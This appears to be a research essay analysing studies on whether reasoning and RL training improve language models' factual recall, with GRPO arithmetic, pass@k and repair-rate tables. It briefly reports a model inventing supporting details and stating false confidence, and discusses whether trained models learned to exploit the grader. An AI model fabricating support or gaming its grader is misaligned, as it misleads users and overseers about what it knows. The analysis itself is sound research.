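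Even a real gap would not show whether the model settled on its answer before or after producing the supporting details. A model that has settled on Göttingen may invent a childhood there to support that answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes such a case in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In its trace, the model first suggested "maybe in 2005", then made up support and said it was "fairly sure" of the same wrong year.

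More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of the 14 models tested. The accuracy of o4-mini barely changed when it wrote more than eight times as much. More reasoning also made some models more likely to answer. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer. This tendency could inflate pass@k when reasoning is on, because models would make more guesses.

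Zhao and colleagues also argue that computation on a fixed model cannot add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, beyond what the model already contains. This is right, and it limits what reasoning can find, but a direct answer can still miss information that the model contains. Their experiments don't contradict *Thinking to Recall* either, because they mostly compare shorter with longer reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

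### Training a model to reason toward its own knowledge

If reasoning helps with recall, training might make it help more. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first checked whether four models already reasoned about facts as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on two sets of factual questions by 0.8 points on average. Preventing the models from reasoning lowered it by 6.9 points.

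They then trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model made eight attempts at each question. An exact answer earned a reward of 1, a longer answer containing the right one earned 0.5, and a badly formatted response lost 0.1. The reasoning itself earned no reward. Training made better-than-average attempts more likely. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the original model on its own traces that led to correct answers.

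The table shows how often a correct answer appeared in the final answer that a second model extracted from each response:

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on correct traces | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

RL produced statistically significant improvements in the first three scores, including two on tests the model had not been trained for. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much further, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain must come from better formatting, because responses before RL already contained the right answer 60.1% of the time. The increase on SimpleQA, the hardest of the four tests, was not significant, so this is weak evidence that such training helps models recall the most obscure facts.

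It is also unclear whether the model learned to reason better. Its reasoning traces on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt say the traces do not look consistently better. Often the trained model named the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one wrote "Rudyard Kipling" and stopped. At least in this case, training seems to have led the model to give the right answer directly, without first recalling related facts.

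Another trace looks more like a search through possible answers. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant, the trained model considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the right answer. It may have recognised Mexico as correct or picked the most plausible country for a Spanish name.

### Recall, inference or a narrower guess

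Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking could produce a correct answer. Their example is the question of where Oasis played their first gig, which was at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might let the model reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played the Boardwalk. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

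More variety cannot make a model right nearly every time, so they reject it as the main explanation of why thinking helps models trained to think. They favour retrieval over inference, partly because thinking helped mostly with facts that, by WikiProfile's test, the models had stored. They acknowledge that this does not rule out inference, since a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

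Inference and guessing also overlap. A model that knows Oasis came from Manchester can list the city's clubs, but it still has to choose one. If a trace establishes that Noether came from a Bavarian university town, the model can narrow the choice to Erlangen, Munich and Würzburg. Guessing evenly among them would give about 43 correct answers in 128, which would look like a well-established memory. Narrowing the field would also widen the pass@k gap. Cutting 1,000 equally likely answers to 100 raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.1% to 1%, as in the earlier example, without any memory of the fact.

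*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts correct answers into three categories. An answer counts as exact recall only if the model is confident and no shortcut explains the answer. Confident answers that depend on a shortcut count as heuristics, and unconfident answers count as guesswork. Inferring Noether's birthplace from her father's job would therefore be a heuristic, however often the model got it right.

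Researchers could separate recall from inference by asking about people for whom the obvious inference is wrong, such as a mathematician born far from where her father taught. A model that recalls the birthplace should still get it right. They could also change Max Noether's university to Tübingen in a reasoning trace. If the model then says that Emmy was born in Tübingen, it was probably inferring her birthplace. Finally, they could give the original trace, without the answer, to a model that never learned the fact. If that model also answers correctly, the trace contains enough information to infer or guess the answer.

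Invented biographies would allow a cleaner test, because nobody can infer one fact in them from the others. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography per person, it associated the employer with the earlier details rather than with the name. If such a model learned to write out the rest of the biography before answering, and then named the right employer far more often than chance, it would have recalled the employer by reasoning.

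## Reinforcement learning that makes rare answers common

Training can also raise the chance that a model gives the right answer without reasoning first. Ma and Hewitt let their model reason before it answered, both during reinforcement learning (RL) and afterwards. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues instead told models to answer immediately, rewarded correct answers, and then tested the models on facts that the training questions had not asked about. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, three small models correctly answered an average of about 25% of the test questions before training and 39% afterwards.

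### The set-up

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, all tuned to follow instructions. Besides Natural Questions, the researchers used TriviaQA, SimpleQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. They trained a separate copy of each model for each test, using 10,000 questions for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 for PopQA and 2,000 for SimpleQA. An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not.

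If the same fact appeared in both training and the test, a model could pass by memorising it during training. To prevent this, the researchers found the most similar training questions for each test question and had a language model judge whether any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 511 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA.

Two questions counted as asking for the same fact only if they asked for the same property of the same subject. In an example from the instructions, one question asks who wrote the Harry Potter series and the other asks which author created Hermione Granger. These count as different facts, so the filter could let one into the training set and the other into the test set, though such close pairs may be rare.

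### One training step

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model gives five answers, sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. GRPO compares each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group to get its advantage:

A = (r − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

Suppose a model names Noether's birthplace as "Göttingen" three times, "Munich" once and "Erlangen" once. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. "Erlangen" gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make each answer more or less probable, in proportion to its advantage.

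| Correct answers among the five | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | none to penalise |

If all five answers are wrong, or all five are right, they have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the other four are wrong. But a fact with an accessibility of 1 in 128 turns up in a group of five only about 4% of the time, so the model learns nothing about it from the other 96% of groups.

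If each town is a single token and the step affects only this question, the step changes each town's softmax score in proportion to the summed advantages of the samples that named it. That sum is +2 for "Erlangen", −1.5 for "Göttingen" and −0.5 for "Munich". If "Göttingen" starts out 127 times as probable as "Erlangen", the score for "Erlangen" has to rise by about 4.8 (the natural logarithm of 127) relative to the score for "Göttingen" before greedy decoding changes its answer. Each step is small, so that increase takes either many successes on the same question or help from training on other questions, which changes the same parameters.

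### Accuracy before and after training

The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly with greedy decoding, before and after RL:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
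| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Yang and colleagues summarise these results as an average relative gain of about 27%. Without SimpleQA, the average for the other three tests is 36%. The changes on SimpleQA are all under one percentage point, in both directions, on about 2,200 questions, so they are probably noise.

Larger models gained about as much. On Natural Questions, the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 improved by 17, 14 and 15 points, compared with 13 for the 7-billion version. After training, the 7-billion version scored 34.1%, almost the same as the 72-billion version before training (34.6%). Replacing GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, gave similar results. Models trained on one test also improved on the others, except when either test was SimpleQA.

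Some of the measured improvement probably comes from grading. The grader rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers sampled before training but only 5 of the 64 sampled afterwards, which suggests that the trained models phrased their answers in ways it accepted more readily. Between the two batches of 100 answers, accuracy rose by 14 points according to the grader but by 8 according to human annotators. The samples are too small to measure this effect well, but if the same rejection rates applied to Natural Questions, the average gain there would shrink from about 14 points to about 12, which is still large.

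When the researchers rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer during training, the three models gained just 1 to 4 points on Natural Questions. The researchers attribute the small gains to sparse rewards, because exact matching rejects many correct answers.

### Other ways to get the same answers

Yang and colleagues compared RL with three other kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) shows it pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the better one, here the reference answer over the model's most frequent wrong answer in 16 samples. Rejection fine-tuning has the model answer each question five times, picks one of the correct answers if there are any, trains on it, and repeats with the updated model. These are the average scores of the three models:

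| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% |
| RL | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% |

RL did best on all three datasets, but its lead varied widely. On PopQA, plain supervised fine-tuning achieved four-fifths of RL's gain, and for Qwen2.5 7B the two were nearly equal (22.1% and 22.3%). On Natural Questions, supervised fine-tuning achieved only a tenth of RL's gain.

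The researchers argue that RL scores higher because it alone both learns from the model's current answers and penalises the wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning also learns from current answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones, so its lower scores suggest that the penalty helps. However, the two methods also emphasise different questions. Rejection fine-tuning gives equal weight to a question the model always gets right and one it got right once in five tries, while GRPO ignores the easy question and reinforces the single correct answer to the hard one most strongly. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of penalising wrong answers from that of concentrating on hard questions.

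Two methods that don't change the model's parameters helped far less than RL. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers barely helped, as in *Inside-Out*, and using 8 or 64 samples made little difference. Asking the model to think step by step helped more, but the gains varied across models and tests.

### Which wrong answers the training corrected

To find out which questions had improved, the researchers took the test questions that each model had answered wrongly with greedy decoding and counted the correct answers in 128 samples from before training. They then calculated a repair rate, the share of these questions that the trained model answered correctly. For Natural Questions, the rates were roughly these:

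| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9 to 16 | 52% |
| 65 or more | 84% |

The repair rate rose steeply with the count in all three models, and the pattern was the same on TriviaQA. A question with one correct answer in 128 was therefore more likely to be repaired than a question with none, but much less likely than a question with ten.

The model answered the questions in the bottom row correctly in more than half of its samples but still failed them with greedy decoding. Any single wrong answer is very unlikely to have been more probable than the right one. Greedy decoding may have started down a wrong path at the first token, as in the earlier example of "Munich", or the right answer's probability may have been split among several names. The grader may also have rejected the wording that greedy decoding produced. Correcting such failures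 requires little or no improvement in recall.

The top row is more surprising, although a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. Whether these repairs reveal stored facts depends on how often a trained model would guess correctly. Repair rates also include only improvements. Any further training changes some of a model's answers, and a few wrong ones will become right by chance. The repair rate of a model trained equally long on random rewards would show how many.

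None of these questions appeared in training, so the improvement must come from something that carries over from one question to another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show one way this can happen. They taught small models the capitals of invented countries, using only statements such as "The capital of X is Y", and then prompted them with a list entry, "- Capital of X:". A model that had previously seen only statements never completed the entry correctly, but one that had previously practised on other countries' capitals in five formats, none of them the list format, was right 97.7% of the time. Practising with the wrong capital for every country still raised accuracy to 64%.

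Practice in answering questions can therefore make a fact available without teaching that fact. Something similar may have happened in *Beyond Reasoning*, but its models had already been trained extensively to answer questions, so an unfamiliar format probably wasn't their main problem.

### One sample after training, sixteen before

Yang and colleagues also measured pass@k before and after training, for up to 256 samples. The trained models did as well with one or two samples as the original models did with 16 or 32. They stayed ahead up to at least 64 samples, but the gap had nearly closed by 256.

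If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 128 to 1 in 2, pass@k for that question rises by 49 percentage points at *k* = 1 but by only 13 at *k* = 256, because the original model would usually have found the answer in that many samples. If training raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, pass@k still rises by 97 points at *k* = 256. Curves that nearly meet at large *k* therefore suggest that few questions improved that much. More could have done so, though, because pass@k is averaged over questions and others could have become less accessible at the same time.

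*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, the original model scores higher than the RL-trained one once *k* reaches the hundreds, and the trained model solves almost no problems that the original cannot. On factual questions, the trained models were still ahead at 256 samples, though they had lost most of their lead.

### Training only on questions the model never got right

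The most unexpected result comes from an experiment on the training questions. Yang and colleagues sorted these by the number of correct answers in 128 samples and trained new models on one group at a time, using the same number of questions from each. They measured how much of the full gain each group recovered:

recovered share = (accuracy with the group − accuracy before training) / (accuracy with all the data − accuracy before training)

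Averaged over three models and two tests (Natural Questions and TriviaQA), the results were:

| Training questions | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 0 correct in 128 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 correct | 70% |
| 65 or more correct | 31% |
| 0 correct and 3 to 64 correct, combined | 100% |

The researchers left out questions with one or two correct answers, so they did not directly test the case of one in 128. The weak result for easy questions makes sense, because most of their groups contain five correct answers and teach the model nothing. Questions with no correct answers should have a similar problem, because most of their groups should contain only wrong answers, but they were the most useful questions.

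On these questions, the average reward during training started near zero and rose steadily. Yang and colleagues infer that the model occasionally produced a correct answer that had not appeared in the 128 samples, and that training then reinforced it.

This explanation is harder to square with the number of samples. The model answered each question five times in each of eight passes through the data, so it had only 5 × 8 = 40 attempts, fewer than the 128 that had found nothing. If the true rates stayed as they were, these would be the chances:

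| True rate of correct answers | Chance of none in 128 samples | Chance of at least one in 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 18% |
| 1% | 28% | 33% |
| 2% | 8% | 55% |

A question with a true correct-answer rate of 0.5% has about an even chance of landing in the group with no correct answers. The chance that it yields any reward during training is only 18%, rising to 33% for a question with a true rate of 1%. At their original rates, most questions in this group would never have produced a correct answer during training, unless most had true rates near the top of the possible range.

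The rates did not stay fixed. Training on some questions can raise the chance of success on others, as it evidently did for the test questions. On those with no correct answers in 128 samples, full training raised accuracy from zero to between 6% and 13%, although the model never earned a reward on them. The same spillover would raise the average reward on the training questions, so a rising reward does not show that lucky successes on individual questions caused the improvement. To separate the two effects, one could record which questions produced a correct answer early in training and check whether they improved more than the rest.

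A few successes spread over many questions may be enough to start the process. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes a hammer is needed instead. When the models rarely tried the hammer, RL either taught them to respond to a failure by switching tools in nearly all the puzzles or taught them nothing. The best predictor was how many groups of attempts, over the whole run, were expected to include at least one win by switching tools. With about 10 such groups expected, one run in ten succeeded, compared with half of runs at 35 and nine in ten at 80.

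We can make the same count for factual questions. About 1,800 questions, or 18% of the training data, had no correct answers. If each had a true rate of 0.5%, eight passes would produce about 360 groups of five with a correct answer. Even at a rate of 0.05%, there would be about 36. The threshold of 35 comes from a toy world, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it changes with the learning rate and model size, so we shouldn't expect it to hold here. But the count shows that a training set can contain many successes even when most of its questions have none.

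However, the puzzles share a rule: try the other tool when the usual one fails. In one run, the model's probability of switching tools on one kind of obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, even though it never tried the alternative tool on that kind of obstacle during training. No such rule connects Noether's birthplace to a musician's record label. If rewarding one answer helps with the other, the model must be learning something more general about how to answer.

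The result for these questions also undermines the researchers' main explanation for SimpleQA. They suggest that RL failed there because the models almost never produced correct answers to learn from. But the models could answer about 4% of SimpleQA's 2,000 training questions with greedy decoding. The roughly 1,800 questions with no correct answers in 128 samples gave them even less to learn from, and training on those worked well. The main difference seems to be in the test questions. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues suggest that these models don't know the answers to most SimpleQA questions, which would also explain why training on the other tests did not help with it.

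### Follow-up experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly since its publication in May 2026. The closest attempt is by Ying and colleagues, who ran the method as a baseline for their own. They trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and included retrieved facts in the prompt. They then tested the models on single-fact questions:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
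|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.7 → 28.5 | 30.8 → 32.0 |
| TriviaQA | 51.6 → 52.0 | 50.9 → 51.9 |
| PopQA | 18.0 → 18.3 | 19.6 → 20.3 |

These gains are much smaller than those in *Beyond Reasoning*, where training on one test clearly helped with others. The set-up differs too much for this to count as a failed replication, and researchers have little reason to tune a competing method carefully. But the results suggest that the benefit depends on what the model is trained on, and that rewarding correct answers to just any factual questions is not enough.

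Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, report a smaller gain on TriviaQA and a side effect. They trained six open models with GRPO, allowing them to reason first, and test accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 9.3 in *Beyond Reasoning*. The difference is not surprising, because they used about a third as many training questions and the models had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

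The side effect arises because GRPO rewards everything in a response that ends with the right answer, including any false statements along the way. Atmakuru and Goyal turned such statements into multiple-choice questions, each with the false statement as one of the options. Across TriviaQA and a set of questions about stories, the models chose the false statement 4.8 percentage points more often after training on a response that contained it. The increase was 0.2 points for false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set. The models learned false statements about as well when they had retracted them later in the same response.

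The effect was strongest for the questions with the fewest correct responses. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because a lone correct response gets the largest advantage. So RL can add new content to a model's parameters, at least for the questions it trains on. The models in *Beyond Reasoning* wrote no reasoning that could contain such statements. But when one of them guessed a training answer correctly and the other four answers in the group were wrong, the guess received an advantage of +2, the same as a recalled fact.

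## What the low-probability-tail account assumes

To explain their results, Yang and colleagues propose that before RL, the models had already stored the correct answers to many questions they got wrong, but gave those answers too little probability for greedy decoding to choose them. In their account, RL moved these answers from the low-probability tail to the top of the distribution without adding facts. Counts of correct samples cannot establish that the answers were stored, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge by calling accessibility a practical proxy. Their account therefore depends on several assumptions that they did not test directly.

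An idealised version of the process has a simple formula. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, a study of RL for reasoning, derive the smallest change to a model's output distribution that raises its success rate on a question to a given level. If the correct answers have a total probability *c* before the change, their total afterwards is

c′ = e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

where β is the strength of the push. The change multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β, so raising "Erlangen" from 1/128 to an even chance takes a factor of 127. An answer that starts at zero stays there.

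This formula describes questions whose answers earn rewards, so it does not apply directly to the test questions in *Beyond Reasoning*. Even on training questions, penalising wrong answers does little to raise the probability of answers in the tail. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that when training penalises a token, nearly all the probability it loses goes to other tokens that were already likely. Suppose a model gives "Göttingen" a probability of 0.60, "Munich" 0.39 and "Erlangen" 0.01, each as a single token. If training slightly penalises "Göttingen", about 99.5% of the probability it loses goes to "Munich".

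### Memories or guesses

The account assumes that most of the correct answers in the tail come from stored facts. If they were lucky guesses, training would have no stored fact to uncover. The best evidence for this assumption is the repair rates. If RL had only replaced each wrong greedy answer with a random draw from the model's earlier answers, it would have repaired a question with 9 to 16 correct answers in 128 between 7% and 13% of the time. The actual rate on Natural Questions was about 52%. Something therefore favoured the right answer over the others, and a stored fact is the obvious candidate.

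The comparison is less reliable for questions where none of the 128 sampled answers was graded correct. Random draws would fix at most about 2% of these questions, and RL fixed 6% to 13%, but the grader may have rejected correct answers to some of them.

The extra information also may not be about the subject of the question. A model might learn in training that quiz questions usually have well-known answers, and favoring them would beat random draws even if the model had no memory of the particular fact.

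Guessing is a bigger problem when many answers are sampled. Wu and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each of 433 SimpleQA questions from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at least one answer was right for 23.3% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.6% with the same number of samples, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 27.0% with 1,024. We would expect the largest model to hold the most facts, but it did worse than the 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that much of the models' success comes from the number and variety of their guesses, although the different sample sizes make the comparison rough.

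### The same share or the same questions

With 256 samples per question, the models before and after RL found a correct answer to nearly the same share of questions. Yang and colleagues infer that the original models could usually reach the facts that RL unlocked. This follows only if the models succeeded on mostly the same questions. If each model succeeds on 600 out of 1,000 questions, the overlap could be anywhere from 200 to 600.

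*Beyond Reasoning* reports only totals, but Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. These are their results for SimpleQA. The model names refer to the RL-trained versions, and each row compares one with the model it started from:

| RL-trained model | Samples per question | Both succeeded | Only after RL | Only before RL | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 2,048 | 75 | 3 | 26 | 329 |
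| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,048 | 144 | 10 | 23 | 256 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,048 | 147 | 13 | 20 | 253 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 1,024 | 115 | 1 | 2 | 315 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 1,024 | 159 | 3 | 5 | 266 |

The overlap is large. In every row, the original model had also succeeded on at least 92% of the questions that the trained model got right. This only weakly supports Yang and colleagues' inference, because developers had trained these five models mainly on mathematics, code and puzzles, which gave them little opportunity to learn new facts. The overlap could be smaller where accuracy on facts rose by 14 points.

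Some of the differences in the table are noise. If a question has a true success rate of 1 in 2,048 in both models, there is nearly an even chance that exactly one of them succeeds. This noise affects gains and losses equally, so it could explain Skywork's 13 and 20 but not ProRL's 3 and 26.

*What Outcome RL Buys* handles the same problem by taking the trained model's score on problems the original model never solved and subtracting the original model's score on problems the trained model never solved. It also rechecks problems that only one of the models solved. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved in eight tries, just 3.5% held up after resampling or a reading of the solutions.

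A complete overlap would show that RL had not extended what the model could produce, but not whether the correct answers came from knowledge or guessing. For example, two models would also overlap if both guessed the right US state.

### Recall, wording and popular answers

Because Yang and colleagues removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training set, they interpret the gains as better recall. The gains could also come from answers in a form that the grader accepts more readily. To check the grader, human annotators marked 100 answers from before RL and 100 from afterwards, with 25 from each combination of two models and two tests. Yang and colleagues also ran five other language models as graders on the same answers:

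| Marked by | Correct before RL | Correct after RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 56 | 64 | +8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (used in training) | 45 | 59 | +14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | +8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | +6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | +9 |

The models may have partly learned to phrase answers the way the training grader preferred, but grades from DeepSeek-V3.2, which played no part in training, show the same 14-point improvement. The samples are also very small. If the two batches are independent, the 95% interval for the human figure runs from about −6 to +22 points, which includes both the grader's 14 points and no improvement.

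None of the graders accepted an answer that the annotators had rejected, and agreement between grader and annotators rose from 89% to 95%. Yang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models did not learn to exploit the grader. The rise in agreement is weak evidence for this, because it came entirely from fewer false rejections.

The upper limit on false acceptances also rises, from about 3.7% for all 80 wrong answers to 8% for the 36 from after RL, which matter most here. If the grader accepted 8% of wrong answers after training and none before, this would explain about 5 of the 14 points gained on Natural Questions. Nothing in the audit suggests that this happened. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 wrong answers with no false acceptances.

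The gains of only 1 to 4 points under an exact-match reward are hard to interpret. This reward trains the model to use the wording of the reference answers, so if RL improved only wording, we might expect larger gains.

However, exact matching also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. If the reference is "Erlangen" and a group of five answers contains "Erlangen" once, "Erlangen, Germany" twice and "Göttingen" twice, then "Erlangen" gets an advantage of +2 and the other four get −0.5 each. Both "Erlangen, Germany" answers are correct but receive the same penalty as the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains to sparse rewards, but they also found that the questions with the sparsest rewards were the most useful for training, which fits poorly with that explanation. Penalties for correct answers seem at least as good an explanation.

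Supervised fine-tuning is a better comparison. It trained the models on thousands of reference answers, which teach the usual form of an answer and which answers are common, but it raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 1.4 points on average. Most of RL's gain there probably came from something other than learning these patterns, although Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unknown facts can damage recall of known ones, which may have hidden some of fine-tuning's benefit. On PopQA, fine-tuning achieved four-fifths of RL's gain, so form and frequency could explain most of the improvement.

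The filter against repeated facts still allowed a test question to have the same answer as a training question. A model that was rewarded for answering "J.K. Rowling" in training may give that name more readily in the test. Separate results for test answers that did and did not occur in training would show how much this affects the results.

### A single scale of accessibility

The account assumes that facts fall on one scale, from those the model almost never produces to those it always produces, and that RL makes the model produce them more often. The repair rates support this, since they rose steadily with the number of correct samples. The number of correct samples before training therefore predicts a good deal about what training will do.

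The number of correct samples does not fully predict which questions RL repairs. If each question had one wrong rival answer and RL multiplied the odds of every correct answer by 10, greedy decoding would switch to every correct answer that started with a probability above 1/11 and to none that started below it. In fact, RL repaired about half of the questions near that level, some of the questions with no correct samples, and only 84% of those where most samples were already right. Differences in grading and in the number of rival answers explain part of this. RL probably also raised the odds more on some questions than on others, for reasons the count does not capture.

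Facts that the model never states when asked directly are a more serious problem. In *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked the right answer first for 9% of questions even though it appeared in none of 1,000 samples. Other facts appeared only after the model reasoned, and models that had learned "Daphne Barrington is the director" could pick the name from a list while giving it no more probability than a random name. A scale based on direct answers puts all these facts at the bottom, next to facts the model never learned. Each finding has weaknesses, but together they suggest that we need at least two measures: how strongly the question brings up the answer, and how well the model can use or recognise the fact with help.

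Training can apparently change one without the other. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA questions from 63.1 to 43.8, while its accuracy on multiple-choice versions barely changed. This resembles the reverse of what Yang and colleagues think RL does. Some of the drop may be due to wording, though, because the right answer's first token remained the model's top choice about as often as before.

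Yang and colleagues could accept all this, because they claim only that RL makes some stored facts easier to state in reply to one kind of prompt. They also warn that a count of zero does not prove a fact is absent. But if stored facts can be out of reach of sampling, a model that still answers a question wrongly after RL may not lack the fact either. The poor results on SimpleQA, for instance, need not mean the models lack the facts it tests.

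### The same dispute in mathematics

Researchers have been arguing since 2025 about whether RL gives models new abilities in mathematics or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes models more efficient at finding solutions within the original model's range, and often narrows that range.

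Lucky answers complicate the argument in mathematics too, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 from the AIME 2024 competition. They also point to their results on code, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

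Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that ordinary pass@k overstates the original models' ability. They counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning several times. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the original up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets and absent on Minerva. This is good evidence that some of the original models' successes after many attempts were luck, but it depends on a fallible checker and on one main pair of models.

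Their measure doesn't work for a one-word answer because there is no reasoning to inspect. "Erlangen" looks the same whether the model remembered it or guessed it. Their analysis of training is more applicable. They show that if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, even though it rewards only the answer.

We can substitute recall and guessing for sound and unsound reasoning. Suppose a model relies on recall for 10% of its answers and guesses the rest, and is right 60% of the time when it recalls and 5% when it guesses. With large groups, the average advantage is then about +1.6 for recalled answers and −0.2 for guesses. If the model has some general way of relying more on recall, rewards on one set of questions could strengthen it and so improve answers to others. Nobody has shown that this happened in *Beyond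 Reasoning*, but it would explain how rewarding a correct answer about a musician's record label could help the model answer a question about Noether's birthplace.

Another reply, *ProRL*, introduced a method for much longer RL training and reported that it expands the range of problems a model can solve. Four of the ProRL researchers later worked with Wu on *The Invisible Leash*, which is less optimistic. It calls a question accessible only if the model's chance of answering correctly exceeds a chosen threshold ε. Even after 8,192 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at the 95% confidence level.

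Across 3,404 questions, one ProRL model solved 48 that its original model had failed, but failed 175 that the original had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the original 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. ProRL kept a clear lead on a few tasks, such as boxnet, where it solved 49% of problems within 16,384 attempts and the original solved 35%.

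Answer format also affected the results here. ProRL had been trained on this collection of puzzles and usually followed the required format, while the original model often wrote its answers in forms that the checker rejected, such as fractions in a different notation. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite the instructions and the checker before they could compare the two models. They also warn that with so many attempts, a checker that accepts even an occasional wrong answer can affect the results.

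The dispute was still open in November 2026. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that RL does extend a model's range, but that further training on problems it can already solve hides this gain in the total number solved. They found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. Resampling alone would produce some of these changes. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of no successes in one round of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of at least one in the next.

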